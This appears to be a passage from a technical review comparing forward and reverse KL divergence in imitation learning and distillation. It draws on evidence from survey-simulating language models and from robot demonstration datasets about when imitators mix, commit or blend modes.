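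*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that fine-tuning needs no special design to match the variety of human answers. It measures how often two independent answers to the same prompt match, and divides the model's rate by the human rate. A ratio of 1 means the right amount of variety, and a higher ratio means too little. If people split 70/30, two of them agree 58% of the time, so a model that always gives the majority answer has a ratio of 1.7. The paper fine-tuned four models on answers to three large social surveys. Three started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and with enough data all four came close to 1. Theory supports this result, since the gap between the two rates can't exceed the square root of the forward KL. But the measure tracks only variety, so a model that reversed the 70/30 split would also score exactly 1.

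Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion with the World Values Survey, one of the same three surveys. Each prompt described a respondent's age, sex, country, religion and broad values in about 60 words and asked the model to answer as that person. Ziaei trained models on 15 questions and tested them on six others, across twelve countries, then measured the spread that remained by dividing the standard deviation of a model's answers by that of the human answers. The most accurate model predicted 57.9% of individual answers and kept half the spread. For Nigeria it kept 11%, compared with 70% to 87% for Western, industrialised countries.

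The two results conflict less than they appear to. Ziaei's most accurate model learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers rather than by imitation. The one model that learned the survey by plain supervised fine-tuning lost much less spread, falling from 0.73 to 0.68. The main tests also took only each model's most probable answer. Sampling from the full distribution barely raised the spread of the two preference-trained models, from 0.50 to 0.51 and from 0.62 to 0.65, so those models had in fact narrowed. Ziaei didn't repeat that check on the supervised model, so its lost spread may be partly due to testing only the most probable answer.

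Predicting each person's answer can also reduce the spread of answers, even when nothing is wrong with the model. If everyone who fits a description has a 60% chance of saying yes, the best guess for each of them is yes, so the predictions contain no disagreement. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) found that conventional statistical predictors lose spread in the same way, and that language models kept more realistic variety but were less accurate.

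Other measurements conflict on whether fine-tuning brings a model's answers closer to the human distribution. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) fine-tuned models to reflect particular cultures. The models then chose the majority's option more often than people, who choose it about 50% of the time. The effective number of options the models used fell from just over 2 to nearly 1, compared with 3.6 for people. But *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) found that fine-tuning brought models closer to human answer distributions even on unseen questions. For example, training on politics improved the match on trust in institutions. However, one of the fine-tuned models became noticeably worse at writing stories and jokes.

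Supervised fine-tuning can therefore preserve the spread of human answers, but good accuracy is no evidence that it has. A model would score higher on Ziaei's accuracy measure if it always gave each country's most common answer. That strategy is right 63.2% of the time but preserves none of the disagreement within a country.

### Acting only where the candidates agree

An imitator that is unsure what to copy can also stop and ask. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed one that keeps a list of candidate models of its demonstrator, each with a probability that it updates whenever the demonstrator acts. It takes seriously every candidate whose probability is at least a small fraction α of the combined probability of that candidate and all those ranked above it. For each action a, after history h, it then uses the lowest probability that any of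 these candidates gives:

P(imitator takes a) = min over candidates π of π(a | h)

These minimums usually add up to less than one. With the probability left over, the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose.

Suppose one candidate goes left with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1, while another goes left with probability 0.6 and right with probability 0.4. The imitator takes each action with the lower of its two probabilities, so it goes left with probability 0.6, goes right with probability 0.1 and asks with probability 0.3. If one candidate always goes left and the other always goes right, both of the lower probabilities are zero, so the imitator always asks.

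Cohen and colleagues prove that the imitator asks questions less often over time and that, with high probability, anything the demonstrator would have been very unlikely to cause stays unlikely. They also bound the reverse KL between what happens under the imitator and what would have happened under the demonstrator, so the imitator may leave out some of what the demonstrator would do but rarely adds anything. In a toy simulation, the imitator started with about half a million candidate demonstrators and learned to recommend restaurants for three fussy clients. It asked a question on roughly 4% of the clients' requests, an average of about 487 times per run, and no client quit in 20 runs. The proofs require the true demonstrator to be among the candidates, which is rarely realistic when the demonstrator is a person.

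The candidates are rival hypotheses about *one* demonstrator, so their disagreement reflects the imitator's uncertainty, which more data can reduce. If several people took turns answering, we could model them as a single demonstrator who chooses at random. Once the remaining candidates agreed that this demonstrator recommends car-free streets half the time, the imitator would stop asking and mix. If the candidates were instead the people themselves, the imitator would ask about this question forever, because one writer always recommends car-free streets and another never does.

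In *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression*, Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023) instead have the imitator query the demonstrator when the gap between its two most probable actions is small compared with its uncertainty. If the demonstrator chooses evenly between two actions, there is no gap, so the imitator can keep querying long after it has learned the split. They extend the method to several experts with different strengths, such as chess openings and endgames, and combine their advice into one choice. Like ILEED, this method works if somebody knows the right answer.

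### Missing names, stereotypes and the choice of whom to copy

Many datasets don't record who demonstrated what. Without that record, a latent code can only sort behaviour by the differences that are easiest to detect, which may not be the ones that matter. Codes learned from the answers about car-free streets might separate long answers from short ones, with each group still containing answers that disagree about the policy.

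Datasets that keep labels often record a group instead of a person, and the label can then stand in for a stereotype. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broadly defined attributes hide differences among the people they are supposed to represent. Ziaei's results for Nigeria look like an example. The prompts described individuals in some detail, yet the most accurate model predicted almost the same answer to a given question for every Nigerian. Mixing in answers from a model without that model's training raised the spread of answers for Nigeria to only 36% of the human spread. A record of one person's earlier answers, as in Spectrum Tuning, is probably a safer label than a nationality, although it requires several answers from each person.

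The developer also has to decide whom a model trained with labels should imitate when it is in use. The model mixes if the developer draws a label at random for each conversation, in proportion to the data, and commits if the developer fixes the label. If users can choose, the developer has to decide which labels to offer and still needs a default for someone who asks whether the city should expand its car-free streets without choosing a label.

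## The case that the model's fit matters more than the divergence

Labels help because they make it easier for the imitator to match each demonstrator. On the fourth view, the outcome depends mainly on how well the imitator matches its source, and the direction of KL matters only when it can't match the source or starts far from it. Zucchet and Linderman explain this reasoning in the case of distillation. They also show that when the student still differs from the teacher, the direction strongly affects how varied the student's output is. In this section, p can be the demonstrators' distribution or a teacher's, and q can be the imitator's or a student's.

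### Why the two directions agree near the optimum

A language model gives each possible next token j a score zⱼ, called a *logit*, and a *softmax* turns the scores into probabilities:

qⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ)

Training adjusts each logit against the gradient of the loss. For the two directions of KL, the gradients are

forward KL: qⱼ − pⱼ

reverse KL: qⱼ ( log(qⱼ/pⱼ) − KL(q‖p) )

When qⱼ is close to pⱼ, log(qⱼ/pⱼ) is approximately 1 − pⱼ/qⱼ. Multiplying by qⱼ gives qⱼ − pⱼ, which is the forward gradient. The remaining term in the reverse gradient, KL(q‖p), depends on the squares of the differences between q and p, so it is negligible when they are small. The two gradients therefore agree to first order, and training follows almost the same path with either divergence.

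On the road where half the drivers go left and half go right, the gradients for the "left" logit are as follows. A positive gradient means training makes left less likely.

| Imitator goes left | Forward KL gradient | Reverse KL gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 90% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 99% | 0.49 | 0.045 |
| 99.9% | 0.50 | 0.007 |

Forward and reverse KL both push the imitator back towards 50%. But if it starts by going left in 99.9% of its runs, the push from reverse KL is about 70 times weaker than the push from forward KL. *D²-OPD* (2026), a distillation method whose targets can include tokens that the student rarely produces, uses forward KL for this reason.

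The agreement also requires q to be close to p in relative terms on every token, which Zucchet and Linderman point out is a much stronger condition than a small average KL. Suppose 1% of writers oppose car-free streets, while the imitator opposes them 0.01% of the time and gives the other answers in the right proportions. Its forward KL is 0.036 and its reverse KL is 0.009, so it seems to fit well by either measure. Yet the forward gradient on the opposing answer is about 21 times the reverse one. The claim that the direction of the KL doesn't matter near a good fit is therefore least reliable for small minorities.

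### Whole answers or single tokens

These gradients concern one token, but the case for reverse KL usually starts from whole answers or whole runs. KL over whole answers is a sum of token-level KLs, averaged over the partial answers that lead up to each token. Forward KL takes those partial answers from the teacher, which makes training *off-policy*, and reverse KL takes them from the student, which makes it *on-policy*. If researchers instead define the loss token by token, they can choose the direction of the KL and the source of the partial answers separately.

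Most on-policy methods also leave out part of the gradient. They correct the student's choice of each token but treat the partial answer before it as fixed, so the update ignores how each token affects the ones that follow. Zucchet and Linderman explain that estimates of the full gradient are noisy and take a lot of compute.

Most language-model implementations of reverse KL drop a term that can decide whether an imitator commits. Suppose the drivers split evenly at a fork. The imitator can copy the left-hand route perfectly, but its best attempt at the right-hand route has a reverse KL of 5 nats. If it goes right with probability r, its reverse KL over whole runs is the KL at the fork plus 5r. This is lowest when r is about 0.7%, so the imitator commits to the left-hand route. The token-level version drops the 5r term and compares only the choice of side at the fork, so it leaves r at 50%,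 and half the runs go badly. Forward KL over whole runs also gives 50%, because it weights the mismatch on the right-hand route by how often the drivers go there.

Where training starts can matter for a similar reason. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (Liu, Wei and Zimmert, 2026) constructs a case with two candidate students. The better one has a large loss in a situation that it almost never reaches but the worse one often does. If training starts with the worse student, that situation appears often in the data, so the better student looks bad and training never switches to it. Common on-policy objectives have this flaw, including token-level forward and reverse KL.

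### Forward KL leaves the imitator too uncertain

Forward KL follows an exact rule when the imitator can't match its source. At an optimum, multiplying all the imitator's logits by 1 + ε can't reduce the loss to first order, whether ε is positive, which sharpens the distribution, or negative, which flattens it.

The forward KL loss is the average of −log q over p, plus a constant. For a softmax, log qⱼ = zⱼ − log Z, where Z is the sum in the denominator. Setting the derivative with respect to ε to zero gives

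E_p(z) = E_q(z)

where both sides are also averages over the contexts in the training data. Swapping one for the other gives

−E_p(log q) = log Z − E_p(z) = log Z − E_q(z) = −E_q(log q)

The right-hand side is the imitator's entropy, H(q). The left-hand side is the *cross-entropy*, the loss in ordinary language-model training, and it equals H(p) + KL(p‖q). Therefore

H(q) = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

When training reaches an optimum, even a local one, the entropy of the imitator q exceeds that of its source p by exactly the remaining forward KL. This holds however poorly q fits p, as long as q has a softmax output whose logits training can rescale. An imitator that fits badly is therefore too uncertain on average, although it can still be overconfident in particular contexts.

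The rule applies to the recorded data, which may vary less than the demonstrators did. If every situation appears once with one action and the imitator memorises them all, its loss and entropy are both zero. This matches what Chia and colleagues found with diffusion policies trained on sparse data, although those policies didn't have a softmax output.

### When reverse KL spreads out too

No such rule exists for reverse KL, which can raise or lower entropy. For example, suppose an imitator can't distinguish a question about car-free streets in the city centre from the same question about the suburbs. On both questions, half the writers leave the decision to the reader. For the centre, 49% are in favour and 1% against, while for the suburbs 1% are in favour and 49% against. The imitator can give any probabilities to the three answers, but they must be the same for both questions.

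The imitator's best choice is the ordinary average of the two distributions under forward KL, and their geometric mean, rescaled to sum to one, under reverse KL. The second row of the table repeats the calculation with only 30% of writers leaving the decision to the reader, 69% taking one side and 1% taking the other.

| Writers who leave the decision to the reader | Imitator, forward KL | Imitator, reverse KL | Writers' entropy | Entropy, forward KL | Entropy, reverse KL |
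|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 78% | 0.74 | 1.04 | 0.68 |
| 30% | 30% | 64% | 0.66 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

Reverse KL makes the imitator avoid answers that are very rare for either question, so it favours the one that is common to both. This lowers the imitator's entropy below the writers' in the first row and raises it above theirs in the second. Reverse KL doesn't always favour the majority, since the imitator's most frequent answer in the second row is one that only 30% of the writers gave to either question.

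Zucchet and Linderman's toy language model has the same limitation on a larger scale. Each context has its own fixed list of 128 random numbers, and a single matrix shared by all contexts turns each list into logits for 64 tokens. The student can therefore match the teacher in only a limited number of contexts. With few contexts, it matches the teacher under either forward or reverse KL. With more, forward KL always raises the student's entropy above the teacher's. Reverse KL lowers it at first, then abruptly raises it once there are too many contexts. The same switch happens when the teacher spreads its probability over too many tokens.

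The reason is visible when reverse KL is split into two terms:

KL(q‖p) = −E_q(log p) − H(q)

The first term moves the student towards tokens to which the teacher assigns high probability, and the second spreads the student's probability over more tokens. If the teacher's distribution is nearly flat, the first term is almost the same for every token, so the second dominates. In that limit, both directions of KL have the same solution. The student's entropy rises above the teacher's by a fraction 1 − h/n of the gap between the teacher's entropy and the maximum, where h is the length of each list and n is the number of contexts. With 2,048 contexts the fraction is 94%, so the student learns very little about which tokens the teacher makes more likely.

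### Tests on language models

Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning minimise forward KL, so a trained model's entropy should equal its cross-entropy loss on its training data. Zucchet and Linderman tested this on OLMo 2, a family of models with published training data, at sizes from 1 to 32 billion parameters. The two matched closely after both pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, when measured on the data each model had last seen. They also matched for eight Pythia models at the end of pretraining. These models therefore usually fail by putting some probability on continuations that the data don't support, as the covering position would predict.

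Fine-tuning lowered the models' entropy, even though it used forward KL, because the fine-tuning data vary less than ordinary text. Forward KL is expected to make a model more uncertain than its data, but the model's output can still have little variety if the data vary little.

Zucchet and Linderman distilled three teachers of different sizes into Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a small pretrained model, using maths problems. They trained with each direction of KL on both on-policy and off-policy data, for twelve runs in total. Forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it, with every teacher and both kinds of data. On-policy data also raised entropy slightly, but the direction of KL had two to three times as much effect. The size of the teacher hardly mattered. Each combination had only one run, but the pattern was the same for all three teachers. This goes against a strong form of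 the fourth view, that the divergence never matters much in practice. The direction mattered here for students that were much smaller than most of their teachers and didn't start close to them.

The effect of direction can also build up as training continues. In *self-distillation*, the teacher is a version of the student that sees extra information, such as a correct solution. This information makes the teacher less varied, the student copies it, and the next teacher starts from the narrower student. When Zucchet and Linderman trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way on chemistry questions, reverse KL made its entropy collapse. Entropy also collapsed under a divergence halfway between the two directions if the teacher was always the current student, but not if it followed the student slowly. Human demonstrations don't change as the imitator narrows, so ordinary imitation has no such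 loop unless developers add the model's own answers to its training data.

### Does mode-seeking happen in language models?

The modern case for reverse KL in language models goes back to *MiniLLM* by Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023). They argued that a large teacher has many more ways of answering than a small student can represent, so a student trained to cover them all would produce text that the teacher rarely would. They illustrated this by fitting a single bell curve to a distribution with several peaks.

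Unlike most later work, *MiniLLM* kept the part of the gradient that credits each token for what follows. As a result, some students repeated phrases that the teacher scored highly, and the objective favoured short or even empty answers. Gu and colleagues addressed the repetition by sampling each token from a mixture of 20% teacher and 80% student, and the short answers by adjusting for length. The resulting students followed instructions better than students from standard distillation, with a negligible loss of diversity according to the paper. The first prominent success of reverse KL in this field is therefore weak evidence that students commit.

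Wu, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models*, replied that the bell-curve picture doesn't apply. It assumes a student with a single peak and continuous outputs, whereas a language model chooses from a list of tokens and can give high probability to several of them. They proved that the gradient of either divergence is zero for every token only when the student's distribution q equals the teacher's distribution p. In small simulations, both directions reached the teacher's distribution within 200 to 250 passes over the data, but forward KL fitted the common tokens first and reverse KL fitted the rare ones first. Real distillation runs often stop after 10 to 20 passes, so these early differences could persist.

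Wu and colleagues also distilled two pairs of real models and scored the answers by their overlap with reference answers. Reverse KL did better in five of six comparisons, by 0.1 to 1.7 points on scores between about 17 and 29, and forward KL did better in the other, by 0.8. They call the gap minor. But overlap with a reference answer is a weak measure of how many kinds of answer a student can give.

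Wu and colleagues' proof also assumes that the logits for each context can take any value. In a real network, all the contexts share the same parameters, so changing the logits in one context changes them in others. They are right that a language model, unlike a single bell curve, doesn't have to choose one peak. But a small student may still fail to match its teacher, and the car-free streets example shows that when this happens, the two directions can have different optima even for a softmax.

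Luong, Tran and Chen (2026), in *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation*, make this objection and describe a way in which reverse KL can favour the most common answer. Let m be one answer, and let p̂ and q̂ be the distributions over the remaining answers, rescaled to add up to one. Reverse KL is then the KL for a yes-or-no choice between m and everything else, plus

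(1 − q_m) KL(q̂‖p̂)

The imitator can shrink this second term by matching the other answers better or by giving m more probability. Suppose 60% of writers recommend car-free streets, 39% leave the decision to the reader and 1% oppose them. An imitator that can't tell the last two answers apart has to give them equal probability. Forward KL keeps the recommendation at 60% and gives the other two 20% each, which is twenty times the opposition's true share. Reverse KL raises the recommendation to 83% because the imitator can't match the two minority answers, even though it could have matched the majority's share exactly.

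Luong and colleagues found that students trained with reverse KL had an average confidence of 0.91 in their predictions, compared with 0.75 under forward KL. The share of distinct word pairs in their output was also lower, at 0.600 compared with 0.755. A second measure of diversity, based on how much the answers overlap with each other, barely differed. Reverse KL therefore had a clearer effect on the students' confidence than on the variety of their answers.

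Reverse KL also reduced variety in another recent study. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Jin, Min and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model was seriously uncertain about its next token on competition maths problems. The teacher was uncertain at 18.5% of tokens, but a student trained with on-policy reverse KL was uncertain at only 6.8%. Adding forward KL wherever the teacher was uncertain raised the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts by 1.4 to 5.1 percentage points over baseline on-policy distillation, across three student sizes. At least some of the variety that reverse KL removed was therefore useful.

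It is less clear which direction gives more accurate students. Luong and colleagues attribute the success of reverse KL to its focus on a few likely tokens, which a small student can match more easily than tens of thousands. But in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026), Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar varied the direction, the data source and the learning rate separately, and forward KL did at least as well. Its students averaged 71% to 73% on three reasoning tasks in every setting, while reverse KL students ranged from 35% to 72%. At its best, reverse KL was almost as good, but its results depended much more on the learning rate and the data. An earlier comparison that tested only one setting could therefore have favoured either direction.

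A student can also commit for reasons unrelated to the direction of the KL. In *Rethinking Reverse KL as Adaptive Entropy Distillation*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2026) reweight the two terms of reverse KL, putting weight λ on matching the teacher and 1 − λ on entropy. The best student then has probabilities proportional to the teacher's probabilities p raised to the power λ/(1 − λ). Equal weights give back p. If λ is ⅔, the power is 2, and a 70/30 split becomes 84/16. If λ is ⅓, the split becomes 60/40. The student can represent the teacher perfectly in all three cases, so a good fit guarantees faithful mixing only if the objective's optimum is p.

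### What carries over to human demonstrators

The entropy rule applies directly to supervised fine-tuning on people's answers. To the extent that the imitator fits its data poorly, it will be too uncertain, and the way to correct this is to improve the fit with a more capable model, more informative prompts or longer training. The earlier survey experiments are consistent with this, since the variety of the models' answers approached that of people's answers as the fine-tuning data increased.

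The fit is much harder to measure when the source is human. A teacher model supplies a probability for every token, so researchers can calculate its entropy and the student's remaining KL separately. People supply only answers, and a single answer to each prompt doesn't show how much of the training loss, H(p) + KL(p‖q), comes from each term. The same loss could mean that the writers varied a lot and the model matched them well, or that they mostly agreed and the model matched them badly. Collecting many answers to the same prompt can separate the two terms, but this is practical mainly for short answers, such as survey responses.

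For the same reason, most of the improved distillation methods don't transfer to human demonstrators. Jin and colleagues' method needs the teacher's entropy at each token to determine where to add forward KL. Liu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, reverse KL can be learned efficiently from the teacher's own answers if the teacher also provides the probability of each token it chose. A person writing an answer can't provide even those probabilities. The proof also assumes a fixed upper limit on the ratio of the student's probability to the teacher's for anything the student does, which fails if the student does something the teacher never would.

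A teacher model is also a single source, and its own training may already have changed how often each group's behaviour appears. If 30% of people gave a minority answer but the teacher gives it 5% of the time, a student that copies the teacher perfectly will also give it 5% of the time. Distillation experiments can show that a student is less varied than its teacher, but not which people's behaviour was lost.

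Entropy can't show this either. Drivers who split 70/30 between left and right have an entropy of 0.61, and so does an imitator that goes left 70% of the time and hits the obstacle the other 30%. In text, token-level entropy also mixes choices of wording with choices of view. A model could phrase its recommendation of car-free streets in hundreds of ways and never leave the decision to the reader.

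## How much disagreement robot demonstrations contain

The case for committing and the case for covering both depend on the assumption that demonstrators often do clearly different things in the same situation. Robot researchers can test this more directly than people who work with text, because a robot's actions are numbers and a simulator can repeat a task thousands of times. Demonstrators disagree only when they act differently in the same situation, so a dataset can contain many routes and no disagreement if each route starts from a different place. An imitator that learns only one action per situation can then still reproduce every route.

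### Regression against flow

When demonstrators disagree, an imitator trained by regression has to average their actions or pick one. A *flow policy*, like the diffusion policies described earlier, starts from random noise and can represent several actions for one situation. If disagreement were common, flow policies should clearly outperform regression.

Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, compared flow and regression on 28 robot benchmarks. They suspected that earlier comparisons had favoured flow by giving it better networks, so they used identical networks for both and made the regression version by fixing the noise input at zero. Flow beat regression by more than 5% on only a handful of tasks, all of which needed high precision. The choice of network mattered more than the choice between flow and regression.

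Flow's remaining advantage could still come from representing disagreement. To check, Pan and colleagues built a policy that predicts an action, then predicts again with its first guess as an extra input. In training, the second prediction starts from the demonstrated action with a little noise added, and the policy learns to recover the original. The policy always gives the same action in the same situation, so it can't represent disagreement. The table gives its success rates on the hardest tasks, averaged over three network designs. Tool-Hang requires very precise positioning, and Transport requires long, coordinated movements.

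| Task | Regression | Two-step policy | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-Hang | 46% | 74% | 66% |
| Transport, skilled demonstrators | 50% | 68% | 69% |
| Transport, demonstrators of mixed skill | 14% | 40% | 34% |

Flow's lead over regression on Transport is proportionally largest when the demonstrators differ in skill. The two-step policy does at least as well on the same data, however, so the lead may not show that flow copes better with disagreement. Pan and colleagues conclude that flow policies succeed because they refine an action in several steps and are trained with added noise.

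### Looking for a second mode

Pan and colleagues also examined the flow policies' actions in situations chosen to be ambiguous. In Push-T, where a robot pushes a T-shaped block to a target, they placed the robot on the block's axis of symmetry, so that going left and going right were equally good. In Kitchen, where a robot arm completes four chores in any order, they used a starting position with several possible first chores. In each case, the sampled actions formed a single cluster. This conflicts with Push-T results from Chi and colleagues, who reported that their diffusion policy went around the block on each side about equally often. Both findings come from a few selected situations and different trained models, so neither establishes how often a policy keeps more than one option.

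A broader test executed the average of 64 actions sampled at each step. If half of them led left around the block and half led right, their average would run straight into it. Success fell only from 97% to 95% in Push-T, from 99% to 97% in Kitchen and from 80% to 76% in Tool-Hang.

Finally, Pan and colleagues replaced the human demonstrators with a trained flow policy whose noise they fixed at zero, so the new demonstrations contained no disagreement. Flow beat regression by 78% to 58% on the original human data and by 72% to 64% on the new data. Its lead fell from 20 points to 8, though they describe the narrowing as slight. Disagreement among the human demonstrators could account for a good part of that drop, but the new demonstrations also differed in other ways because a program produced them. In a related test on Tool-Hang, Pan and colleagues added random pauses to a program's demonstrations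 to imitate human hesitation. Flow's average lead was 8 points with the pauses and 15 without them, so this kind of disagreement didn't favour flow.

### Counting modes in the data

These tests examine trained policies, which may have lost modes that the data contain. Datres and colleagues counted modes in the demonstrations. For a given situation, their method collects similar situations from other demonstrations and records what each demonstrator did over the next 10 or 30 steps. It then fits a mixture of bell curves to the situations and actions together, and uses it to compute the distribution of actions at the original situation. Finally, it counts the peaks in that distribution, ignoring any with less than 2.5% of the probability. The situations are included in the fit because slightly different situations can call for different actions, which would otherwise look like disagreement.

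On artificial datasets with 2, 4, 16 and 16 modes, the method found 2.00, 4.00, 15.97 and 15.92. On robot data, the average number of modes per situation was:

| Dataset | Next 10 steps | Next 30 steps |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO (tasks described in words) | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Meta-World (50 arm tasks) | 1.04 | 1.07 |
| Push-T | 1.07 | 1.01 |
| Pushing two blocks | 1.14 | 1.16 |
| Kitchen | 1.14 | 1.23 |
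| Grasping tissue from either side | 1.47 | 2.27 |

Only the tissue dataset, which Datres and colleagues deliberately collected with two modes, has an estimate far above 1. Its two grasps are easier to tell apart over 30 steps than over 10, so the estimate depends on how many future steps it covers.

Demonstrations can average close to one mode per situation and still contain a few important choices. If 7% of situations have two modes and the rest have one, the average is 1.07, yet a single fork in each run is enough to cause a crash. In *MARS Policy*, Jia, An and colleagues (2026) argue that robot tasks often have this structure, with real choices at junctions and nearly fixed behaviour in between. Their policy learns to add noise mainly where similar past movements led to different next actions. Datres and colleagues also suspect that ambiguity is concentrated at starting points and branches.

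Robot tasks also differ in how much their demonstrations vary. *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning With Diffusion Models* (2025) sorted situations and actions into ten clusters each and checked how often situations in the same cluster led to actions in the same cluster. Picking and pushing with an arm were the most consistent, while turning an object with a robotic hand and walking were less so. With only ten clusters, some of the variation probably comes from different situations that share a cluster.

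### Why varied demonstrations can look unanimous

The Kitchen data show little disagreement, even though people completed the chores in many different orders. Pan and colleagues attribute this to the number of measurements in each observation. If each of d measurements is classed only as "high" or "low", there are 2ᵈ possible combinations. Datres and colleagues used Kitchen data with 30 measurements, which gives about a billion combinations, and 566 demonstrations. Real situations occupy far fewer combinations because the measurements are related, but two people will still rarely reach nearly the same situation and act differently.

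An imitator trained on such sparse data can learn one action for each situation and switch abruptly between actions, as in Chia and colleagues' experiment. Pan and colleagues measured how abruptly the policy switches by nudging one action and recording how much the next action changed. In Kitchen, the next action changed by up to about 14 times the size of the nudge under regression and 12 times under flow. In Push-T, it changed by less than the size of the nudge under both.

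This switching makes a regression policy look varied. Over 1,000 Kitchen runs from varied starting positions, regression completed the chores in about as many different orders as flow did. When Datres and colleagues' regression policy pushed two blocks, the order in which it pushed them had an entropy of 0.98 bits, close to the 1 bit of a fair coin toss.

Jia and colleagues, who built the 24-route obstacle course, warn that this can mislead researchers who measure variety over whole runs. They recommend measuring entropy over repeated runs from each starting position, then averaging across positions. An imitator that always does the same thing from the same start then scores zero. The obstacle course has only one starting position, so its entropy figures don't have this problem.

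### Where the disagreement is real

Demonstrators do conflict in the tissue task, which earlier served as evidence for committing. Datres and colleagues recorded 90 demonstrations on a model abdomen, 45 on each side of a spot that the robot must not grasp. Each observation contained only the position of the instrument's tip and whether its gripper was open, so the two sets of demonstrations overlapped closely at the start. The regression policy averaged them and grasped the forbidden spot in all 20 runs.

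The model that collapsed to one side succeeded in 17 of 20 runs, while a flow policy that used both sides equally succeeded in 19 of 20. With so few runs, this difference could easily be due to chance. Results on this task are therefore strong evidence against blending, but they don't favour committing over mixing.

No method was consistently best on the benchmarks where the demonstrations nearly all agreed. Regression did best at pushing two blocks, moving an average of 1.99 of the 2 to their targets, while flow ended training at 0.47 after doing better earlier. In Push-T, flow scored 0.83 out of 1 and regression 0.72. On Meta-World, regression succeeded 58% of the time, flow 34% and the best alternative 74%. Because these differences are so irregular, they probably come more from training and network design than from how each policy handles disagreement.

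More variety can also hurt a policy that is able to represent it. In *Geometric Entropy*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) made a simulated arm approach its target through a point on a circle, and widened the circle to make the demonstrated paths more varied. Across tasks, success rose with variety and then fell. They attribute the rise to wider coverage of situations and the fall to ambiguity about which path to follow. The best amount of variety was lower when the task was easier or the data more plentiful. For a large pretrained model, more variety almost always reduced success.

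### How a latent code loses modes

Some policies represent disagreement with a latent code, as InfoGAIL does, but learn it in a different way. During training, an encoder sees the demonstrated action and produces a code z, and a decoder reconstructs the action from the situation and z. When the robot is in use there is no demonstrated action to encode, so the policy draws z from a distribution called the *prior*. To keep the codes used in training close to the ones it will draw later, training minimises

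reconstruction error + β × KL( codes for this action ‖ prior )

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Datres and colleagues prove that a strong penalty destroys modes. If K modes are equally common, the code has to tell the decoder which one to produce, and this takes log K *nats* of information, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. That is 0.69 for two modes and 2.77 for sixteen. The average KL in the penalty can't be smaller than the information that the code carries about the action. An imitator that ignores the code pays no penalty and has some reconstruction error C. The best imitator's total loss can't exceed C, so its KL can't exceed C/β. If C/β is below log K, the best imitator must confuse some of the modes.

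In practice, modes disappear at β values well below this limit. Datres and colleagues allowed the decoder to choose the wrong mode 10% of the time, which gave a maximum β of 1.25 for an artificial task with two routes. The policy succeeded in 90% of runs at β = 0.1, in 17% at 0.31 and in none at 0.62. With four routes the maximum was 0.36, but success fell from 94% at β = 0.01 to zero at 0.04. ACT, a well-known policy of this type, uses β = 10 by default, and Datres and colleagues expect this to leave it with a single mode. But the limit is proportional to the size of the reconstruction error, so the same β can be more likely to remove modes in one implementation than in another.

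This KL penalty is easy to confuse with the KL between demonstrators and imitator, which the rest of the debate is about. Papers often write the penalty as KL(q‖p), which looks like reverse KL, but here q and p are distributions over codes, not behaviour. The KL between demonstrators and imitator is still the forward one, because these policies are a form of behavioural cloning. Increasing β makes the decoder ignore the code; it doesn't make training mode-seeking. The policy then becomes ordinary regression, which blended the routes in all of the artificial tasks. "Too much KL causes mode collapse" is therefore true of this penalty, but it isn't evidence about reverse KL.

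Another kind of penalty compares only the overall distribution of codes with the prior, so each action can keep a distinct code. This avoids the limit, but the policy may then draw codes that the decoder never learned to use. With one such penalty, 72% of codes from the encoder produced valid routes, compared with 57% of codes drawn from the prior.

### Why smooth samplers produce invalid actions

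Flow and diffusion policies have no such code, but geometry still limits how cleanly they can separate left from right. Suppose a policy turns a random number u into a steering position, going left when u is well below zero and right when it is well above. If the steering changes smoothly with u, some values in the middle must lead to the obstacle. If those values run from −0.2 to 0.2 and u follows a standard normal distribution, 16% of runs will crash. A steeper change between left and right narrows this range.

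Datres and colleagues prove a general version. Let L be the most that the action can change per unit of noise, Δ the smallest distance between two modes, and N the number of modes that each have a probability above τ. The probability B of an action that belongs to no mode then satisfies

B ≥ (N − 1) × (Δ / 2L) × φ(τ)

where φ(τ) is the height of the standard bell curve at the point with probability τ below it. For 16 modes with at least 1% each, this gives B ≥ 0.2 × Δ/L. To keep invalid actions below 1%, L must be at least 20 times Δ. Methods that stabilise training by making networks smoother can therefore cost a policy some of its modes or increase its invalid actions.

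They tested this on artificial navigation tasks with 1,000 demonstrations each. The policy saw one picture at the start and had to plan the whole path. Regression failed in every run. The flow policy's results were:

| Task | Routes | Successful runs | Routes reached | Measured L/Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 2 | 94% | 100% | 7.9 |
| Sequential | 4 | 91% | 100% | 17.7 |
| Radial | 16 | 49% | 99% | 2.6 |
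| Corridor | 16 | 44% | 98% | 1.7 |

In the tasks with sixteen routes, the policy reached almost all of them, but more than half of its runs failed. This fits the success rates of 37% to 52% given earlier for Datres and colleagues' generative policies, although one policy in their full results succeeded in only 34% of runs. The measured steepness was also lowest in these tasks, as the theory predicts.

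The bound explains only part of the failure, though. Even if the successful runs were evenly divided among the routes, the measured steepness would require only about 20% of runs to fail in Radial and 28% in Corridor, but 51% and 56% did. The sixteen-route tasks probably also leave less room for error, since their obstacles divide the same area into many more passages.

### What popular benchmarks can test

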